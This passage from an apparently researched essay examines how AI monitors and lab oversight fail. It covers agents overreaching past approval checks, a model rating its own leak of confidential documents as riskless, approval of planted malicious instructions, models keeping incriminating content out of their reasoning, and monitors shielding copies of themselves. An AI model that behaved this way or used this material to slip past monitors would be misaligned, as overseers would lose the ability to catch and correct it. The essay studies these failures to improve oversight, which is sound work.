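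### How failures changed the checking

The agents never saw D's wrong answers directly. They had to infer them when two agents endorsed different answers or when a wrong password killed someone.

In one condition, D was right for three games and then wrong in the next two. When D was right, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. A single failure in the first game also made most models relax less. Over the next ten games, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about as many checks as it did without a memory, but Sonnet made no more than if D had never failed.

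The models also differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed almost half of its checks at D, up from 7% without a memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to more than a quarter. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, so most of their caution was directed at teammates that had done nothing wrong.

Sonnet and Opus aimed more of their checks at D after two failures in a row than after two failures further apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks in the other nine games at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24%, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the timing of the failures affected how these models distributed their checks more than how many they made.

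Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two failures in a row usually fit the story that D is unreliable better than two separate ones do. Simply counting D's successes and failures would not produce so large a difference. Suppose an agent estimates D's failure rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, a standard way to avoid extreme estimates from little evidence. Over the nine games in which D was right, the estimate would average 42% with consecutive failures and 39% with separate ones. From game 6 onwards, the two estimates would be identical.

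The evidence is weaker for Opus than for Sonnet. When the failures were separate, three of the nine games came after only one failure. If Opus treated those three as it did the games after a single early failure, about 43% of its checks in the other six were on D, which is closer to the 53% after consecutive failures. Each condition also had only ten runs.

If monitors behave this way, they could keep treating a system as suspect long after engineers fixed the cause of a brief outage. They could also give too little scrutiny to a system that fails regularly but never twice in a row.

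### Did trust pay?

GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. Flash's agents checked constantly but rarely submitted a password, and 99% of their deaths in the conditions with failures came from the penalty for inaction. Chen uses this result to argue that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy.

GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust, but it kept more coins than either Claude model when D was reliable because it made few checks from the start. When D failed, it kept fewer coins than both. Making few checks therefore helped an agent with a reliable partner, whether or not the partner's good record was the reason for the low number of checks.

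The game also makes checking unusually expensive. Suppose an agent has four coins, doubts only D's answer and expects nobody else to submit a password. Let e be the chance that D is wrong. Submitting immediately leaves the agent with 4(1 − e) coins on average. Checking first takes one coin and one round, in which the agent has a one-in-four chance of dying, so it leaves an average of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 coins. Checking is better only when

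4(1 − e) < 2.25

which means that D must have more than a 44% chance of being wrong. If a wrong password also did 36 coins' worth of harm to other people, checking would be worthwhile above about 4%.

An overseer is usually in the second position, because a missed failure can harm people outside the team. Chen's figures imply that across the conditions with failures, a GPT-5.1 agent died from submitting a wrong password in about 5% of games, compared with about 0.6% for a Flash agent. The game's scoring still favoured GPT-5.1, because Flash agents died much more often from inaction. If delay did little harm and a wrong answer did a lot, Flash's caution could be the better policy.

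### Monitors without a memory

A monitor with no memory between cases cannot build up trust, because it treats the hundredth report like the first. Anthropic's automated approval check comes close to this in practice, since its block rate in the comparison with paid testers did not fall as sessions got longer.

But a monitor without a memory cannot learn from a bad record either. In the earlier Bayesian formula, it would start every case with the same suspicion p, even if the last ten reports from that agent had been false. It would also repeat a false alarm that someone had already investigated. A developer could keep the record outside the monitor and use it to choose which cases people should also read, while the monitor judged each case afresh.

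Ordinary tests of monitors would not reveal growing trust. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples of good and bad behaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms. Because the models judged each sample separately, the test could not show whether a long run of good behaviour would make them more lenient.

### Models that rate their own actions

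A model can be lenient even when it has no record to rely on. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how correct or risky actions were. Sometimes the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the rating request followed. For comparison, a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. For code, the researchers could compare these ratings with test results. In a new conversation, working code had a 99% chance of being rated higher than faulty code. The chance fell to 92% when the model rated its code in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty code.

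Some of the changes were extreme. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. In one coding setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the project's files.

The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and letting the model reason more did not consistently help. The bias was usually much weaker when another model had produced the action. In the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4 separated good code from bad almost perfectly in every format when another model had written it. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the problem.

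This bias is closer to that of auditors who adopt a client's point of view than to earned trust. It is also easier to fix, since developers can largely avoid it by having the monitor review the action in a new conversation. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how strong the bias is when an agent reviews its own actions after hours of work.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

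Even in a new conversation, a monitor may read the agent's own argument for an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that decides whether to approve the agent's actions. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent can't persuade the check, for example by saying that the user had already agreed. Leaving out tool results also keeps hostile instructions in files and web pages away from the check.

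Many low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the check. For the rest, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

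| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage made the check much less disruptive, but it also let more overreach through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the check may do worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

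In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. An earlier approval can therefore mislead the check within a session, even though its overall block rate is steady.

Anthropic also tried showing the check the agent's messages and the tool results, but the check then performed worse on the overreach cases. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. But it described adding both together and gave no figures, so the result doesn't show whether the messages or the tool results made the check worse. Another version, which saw only the agent's actions, missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

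Explanations and tool results are very different as evidence because an agent writes its own explanations but often doesn't write the tool results, such as a list showing who owns each file. Hiding both from the monitor protects it from persuasion, but also removes evidence it could use to verify the action.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured what tool results contribute. They first tested the checks in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks that deliberately left the user's limits unclear. The checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond those limits. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, but for 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the tool results mentioned the rule that the agent had broken, such as a rule that it could delete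 only the user's own files. Once the researchers added the rules to the requests, the checks approved only 8–26% of the same actions.

They then used a common procedure with nine models to vary the information given to the check. Without the rules, adding tool results did not reduce the miss rate, which went from 58% to 62%. With the rules, adding tool results reduced it from 9% to 2%. The benefit was greatest when an agent tried to cancel a job on a shared computer. The command contained only the job's identification number, so the check needed an earlier result to identify the job's owner. It missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations with the rules alone and 4% with both the rules and the tool results.

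Developers can also give a check some evidence without giving it everything the agent read. Anthropic has since given its check selected facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. It made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in an isolated environment first and showing the approving model a short summary of the effects. In one example, a user asked for a database update, and Claude Code's check allowed a command that also deleted three tables. The summary showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which gave the approving model enough reason to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the intended part of the update. This monitor had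 little to read, because the summaries were typically under a kilobyte long, and they did not include the agent's account.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

OpenAI made the opposite choice for the monitor of its internal coding agents. It reads the full context, including the agent's instructions, actions, tool results and private reasoning. An earlier version used GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

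OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes similar monitoring for customers whenever that model uses tools. The system used inside the company alerts people who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and treats monitoring as additional protection.

A monitor that reads an AI's reasoning may find a harmful plan that a check of only its actions might miss, because each action can look harmless. Anthropic accepts this point and calls the two methods complementary.

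OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every problem that employees independently reported, as well as some they had not. One criticism is that this is a low bar, since employees can report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and employees report only the 20 obvious cases. If the monitor catches those 20 and 30 of the 80 subtle ones, it has flagged everything the employees reported and found more than twice as many cases as they did, but it has still missed half of the 100. Anthropic's 52 cases have a similar weakness, because they too had to be detected.

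A harder test would plant misbehaviour designed to be difficult to detect. There is now less reason to expect that a real agent would give itself away in its reasoning as it worked out how to avoid detection. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most response lengths. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, an absence of alarms is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model can keep more out of its reasoning.

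Another concern is that a lab may use its best model to monitor copies of that model. Starting a new conversation should reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but it would not stop a model from deliberately protecting its copies. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, examine the same work.

### Combining the two approaches

The two companies' choices differ partly because their monitors do different tasks. Anthropic's check decides whether a user has authorised an action, and the agent's opinion is poor evidence of that. OpenAI's monitor also looks for bad intentions, which may appear only in the agent's reasoning.

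A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by the agent's mistakes as well as its arguments. For example, Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, though the model may not have been trying to persuade anyone.

More information can also make a monitor look more thorough than it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in another model's reasoning, with or without a trusted copy of the correct answer. Having the answer raised detection by about 30 percentage points when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion, but showed no sign of helping when faulty reasoning led to the right one. When the researchers supplied a false answer that conflicted with sound reasoning, the monitors flagged that reasoning much more often and usually blamed a specific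 step in the middle. They were apparently comparing conclusions and then finding a fault to explain the difference.

A monitor could treat an agent's explanation as if it were a trusted answer, accepting an action that fits the explanation without checking whether the explanation is true. A lab could reduce this risk by running two monitors separately, one that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions and independent evidence. If either could raise an alarm and neither could cancel the other's, the agent's reasoning could lead to more alarms but could not prevent one from the monitor that doesn't see it. But the lab would have to investigate more false alarms.

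## How much does oversight of AI labs depend on what the labs report?

A lab chooses its own AI monitors, runs them inside the company and tells outsiders how well they work. In a research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, which may make the oversight itself hard for people to verify. Outsiders depend less on the lab's account the more they can see or demand for themselves.

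### Who checks the labs and what they can see

Anyone can test a model that a lab has released, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the lab agrees or the law requires it. This difference matters more as labs use their own models for research. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a lab can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation.

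| Who checks | What they can see without the lab's help | What they can get from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Released models, complaints | Risk reports and incident reports; documents and model access by legal order |
| California's authorities | Released models, reports from the public and whistleblowers | Published safety plans, summaries of internal risks, incident reports |
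| US federal agencies | Released models, complaints | Early access to models; documents and testimony under subpoena |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Released models | Whatever internal data, interviews and model access the lab agrees to |
| Boards | Little beyond what the public sees | Management's reports and any outside review they request |
| Journalists and critics | Released models, public records, accounts from current and former staff | Published reports and replies to questions |

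California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on what companies report. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

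Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not have to be reported.

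The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the penalty were the lab's only loss, then by the earlier inspection formula, a false statement worth $9 million to the lab would be unprofitable only if the state had at least a 90% chance of catching it. A lab that was caught would also lose customers and trust, which lowers the required chance, but the state has no routine inspections that could reveal a false statement.

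European law gives regulators more power to check what labs report. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet those duties. A company that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on such a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The code also generally requires companies to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company searches for qualified ones and finds none.

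Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and impose fines. However, the Act allows these tests when the documents are insufficient or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level. A report that looks complete can therefore delay the test that would show whether it is accurate.

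The US federal government has no comparable law, but it has some access to the labs' models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government can therefore act forcefully without waiting for a lab's report, although outsiders know little about what it tests.

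Outside audits are also about to expand. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

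A company's board could demand an outside review without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request one for the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time.

### One safety report and its reviewer

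METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows how much a reviewer can check. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The model scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they couldn't rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

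Eleven employees chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) had already criticised a similar statement in another Anthropic report. METR objected that the result depended on the follow-up, but it accepted that all five employees had changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had given no direct answer. METR had repeated the mistake in its first review and could correct it in the second only because Anthropic disclosed it.

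The survey's design was a more serious problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer option covered everything from 0% to 50%. A lab where everyone put the chance at 1% would have got the same result as a lab where everyone put it at 45%. The survey also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

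METR could check some of this directly because Anthropic gave it the survey questions. But it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not rule out that employees felt pressure to change their answers, although it saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR also found that the report's summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's internal monitoring were generally consistent with what the company had said in correspondence, but this is weak verification because Anthropic wrote both accounts.

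Anthropic chose most of the internal evidence that METR saw. It sent METR a non-public document describing an internal review, some monitoring results and details of the survey. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from its earlier review. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to keep the supporting evidence out of the public report.

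METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have learned little about how reliable Anthropic's reporting was.

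The review came too late to influence the decision to release Opus 4.6, which was already public when the review began. METR received the supporting document on 6 March, shared a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

METR published two versions of its review. In the original, it criticised the miscount as a significant issue. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount, and so did not object to how the company had presented its evidence. METR recommended the original to readers. If it had published only the updated version, Anthropic's record would have looked better than it was.

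### More access for the reviewer, less evidence for the public

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims repeatedly, with different evidence each time.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage risk | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions, METR's own tests | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
| May: automated research | Risk report, supporting document, correspondence, METR's own tests | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
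| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November: pace of research | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

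In March, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though part of one passage could have been published with little downside. METR also dropped at least three minor objections after Anthropic answered them privately. Readers therefore had to trust both Anthropic's answers and METR's judgement of them.

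In one of those private exchanges, Anthropic admitted that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

By November, METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They could compare the public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) with the private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought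 it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the level Anthropic had set as an early warning. Testing released models could not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

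METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so the public could see less of the basis for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

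With better access, METR no longer had to rely on Anthropic's public report, but its readers now depended on METR's own account. METR reduced this problem by stating where redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it conceded that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

### How independent is the reviewer?

METR does not take money from AI companies or accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It therefore has less financial reason to please a lab than an auditor paid by the company it audits. However, AI companies do give METR significant free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

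METR depends on the labs for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

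These ties resemble the friendships between chief executives and audit committee members that were associated with weaker oversight. But METR's reviews do not suggest that Anthropic has captured it, since it publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and questioned the company's early-warning judgement in November. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change course, whereas METR can only publish its criticism, and Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of several of its reviews.

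Anthropic has since promised something closer to supervision. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it said it had begun giving METR staff access similar to its employees' and was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Even full access would leave a problem that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that labs seldom make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify, and that people are talking about auditing them before the science is ready.

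Some claims are easier to test. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes two exercises in which people spent three weeks attacking a lab's internal monitoring, first at Anthropic in March and then at OpenAI in October. Both found several new weaknesses. The testers could try to get past the monitoring instead of judging it from a description, though they still needed the lab's permission.

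### Testing a lab's public record from outside

Outsiders without access to a lab can also check its work if it publishes detailed enough records. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) covered the review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

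By that count, about 4% of the flaws were marked as fixed. A reader who looked only at the number of discoveries could overestimate how much safer the software had become. But the figure does not show that Anthropic misreported anything. Maintainers usually write the fixes, recent reports take time to address, and some flaws may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger.

VulnCheck needed no cooperation from Anthropic for its review, so the company could not veto the review or choose which entries were counted. But Anthropic compiled the ledger, and counting its entries cannot reveal a flaw that the company left out. Researchers could, however, test individual entries against the software itself.

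### What prompted the scrutiny of autumn 2026?

The strongest public criticism that autumn came from people leaving the labs. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

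Robinson's departure matters especially to anyone who relies on those reports, because he knew how the company wrote them. But it is weak evidence that any particular report was wrong. A former employee may have seen problems the reports left out, or may object to decisions they described accurately. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These measures may bring out more specific claims than a resignation does.

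The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The commission sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how its models are designed, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

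Much of this scrutiny seems to have followed incidents, disclosures and complaints rather than routine checks. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July, and the commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents. Cotra also describes a wave of incidents, after which both labs reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. However, the timing does not prove what caused the investigation. METR had also started its long assessment at Anthropic in August, before the resignations.

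Routine reviews found problems that were unlikely to surface through a complaint, because the problems had not harmed anyone. METR, for example, found a miscounted survey answer, a weak argument and a warning level that the models might already have crossed. But the reviews did not lead to anything as forceful as a subpoena.

### Do overseers of labs check less after good reports?

None of this work measures whether overseers of AI labs check less after good reports. METR's reviews describe its conclusions and much of the evidence it read, but not how many claims it checked or how that number changed as it came to know Anthropic better. The worry that good reports lead overseers to check labs less is therefore based on analogy with auditors, regulators and people who review agents' work.

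METR reviewed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model less thoroughly in October than in March, but the October review gives no sign that earlier good reports were the reason. In March, METR spent three weeks on its review and asked over two dozen questions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered similar ground for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They explained that METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered deeper access. Some of METR's staff were also working on the long assessment at the time.

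Evaluating an AI lab resembles financial auditing in some ways. An evaluator returns to the same lab, depends on its staff for information and may want to stay on good terms with the lab to keep access. If the lab chose what the evaluator saw, a clean review is weak evidence that the lab hid nothing. Regulators with few specialists resemble the environmental inspectors who visited companies less often after those companies reported their own violations, since both have to decide where their limited time will do the most good.

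But Anthropic has not given METR a long run of clean reports. METR found significant problems in the March and May reviews, and by November it was checking more, so the conditions for complacency did not exist. New models also arrive every few months, which gives a reviewer a reason to start again. The people in the flight simulator who stopped noticing failures were watching a machine whose reliability never changed. An evaluator's reputation depends on finding faults, whereas a programmer who approves an agent's work usually wants the work finished.

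The analogy may hold better for people who read the evaluators' reports. A legislator or customer who sees that METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion may ask nothing further and not notice that METR rejected the argument for it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluation. Such doubts could keep readers alert, but they could also lead them to dismiss sound criticism.

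Researchers could test the claim about evaluators by asking them to log which of a lab's statements they check against raw records. They could then see whether the share of statements checked falls after several accurate reports and rises again with a new model. METR's series of reviews is a start, but one evaluator and one lab would not be enough, especially while the terms of access keep changing.

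### How detailed reports help critics

A detailed report can also increase scrutiny, because it gives outsiders specific claims to test. Anthropic had published five employees' answers in another document, the system card for Opus 4.6, so METR knew in March that the five had first given a different answer. If Anthropic had published only the final result, METR might not have known to ask about the follow-up.

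The August risk report had a similar effect. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader interested in cybersecurity picked out of the 186-page report an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's automated safeguards, which the company had not noticed earlier. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz wrote that the report contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His opinion of the company still improved moderately, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

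Mowshowitz trusted Anthropic somewhat more because of what it had admitted, but he also wrote over 12,000 words about the report and called for an outside review of the next one. Readers like him keep checking even when a lab reports well. Most people will not read 186 pages, though, and they may learn only that the lab is unusually open.

His improved opinion also depended on his stated assumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Harsh criticism of detailed reports could discourage candour, just as fines can discourage companies from reporting their own violations. SB 53 offers some protection against hidden omissions. When a lab redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full information for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, as METR did with the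 August report.

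## What keeps checking alive once a relationship is cooperative?

An organisation needs arrangements that keep checks going after its overseers start to trust the reporter, run short of time or become reluctant to ask awkward questions. Some critics read every report from a lab closely, however well the lab has reported before, but an organisation can't rely on having such people. The best evidence on such arrangements comes from inspections and airport security, because researchers have tested few of them on AI.

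### Sending someone new

Rotation replaces overseers before they become too familiar with the reporter. A newcomer has not yet come to trust the reporter and has no relationship to protect.

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed about 427,000 restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. The number rose when a new inspector arrived, fell sharply on that inspector's second visit and rose again with the next newcomer. If restaurants had fixed their problems after the first visit, the next newcomer should have found few.

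Jin and Lee give two reasons for the cycle. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things first. Inspectors look everywhere on a first visit but later concentrate on places where they found problems before. Even after Jin and Lee adjusted for differences in inspectors' standards, new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because they paid more attention. Training all inspectors to the same standard would therefore solve only part of the problem.

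Violation counts are an imperfect measure because a lower count may mean that a restaurant has improved. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* avoids this problem by counting product recalls in the medical device industry over seven years. Recall risk was 21% higher on an investigator's second visit to a plant than on the first, and 57% higher on the third. Inspection results generally predicted recalls well, but they became unreliable as an investigator gained experience at a plant, so a clean result from a familiar investigator was weaker evidence than one from a new investigator. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, co-author Enno Siemsen suggests that familiarity may allow a plant to relax its standards.

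The third-visit estimate is less certain than the second-visit estimate. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. If regulators tend to send investigators back to plants with known problems, some of the extra risk may come from the plants themselves.

The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. A new evaluator, for example, might not have read the earlier document that led METR to question Anthropic's employee survey. An organisation can keep more of this knowledge by replacing one team member at a time, or by sending a newcomer along with the experienced inspector. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen found that adding an inspector to teams visiting oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico led to more sanctions and more severe ones, but they did not study whether the inspectors' knowledge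 of the platform made a difference.

A company that uses AI agents could change reviewers when it installs a new model. The old reviewers' experience is partly out of date by then, so the company loses less by replacing them.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

A new auditor may be no stricter than the last one if both depend on the audited company for their fee. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its environmental audits. Highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one would have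 cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
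- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare false reporting in both groups. The results for particulates, a form of air pollution, show how auditors had been hiding violations.

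| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings | 19% | 14% |

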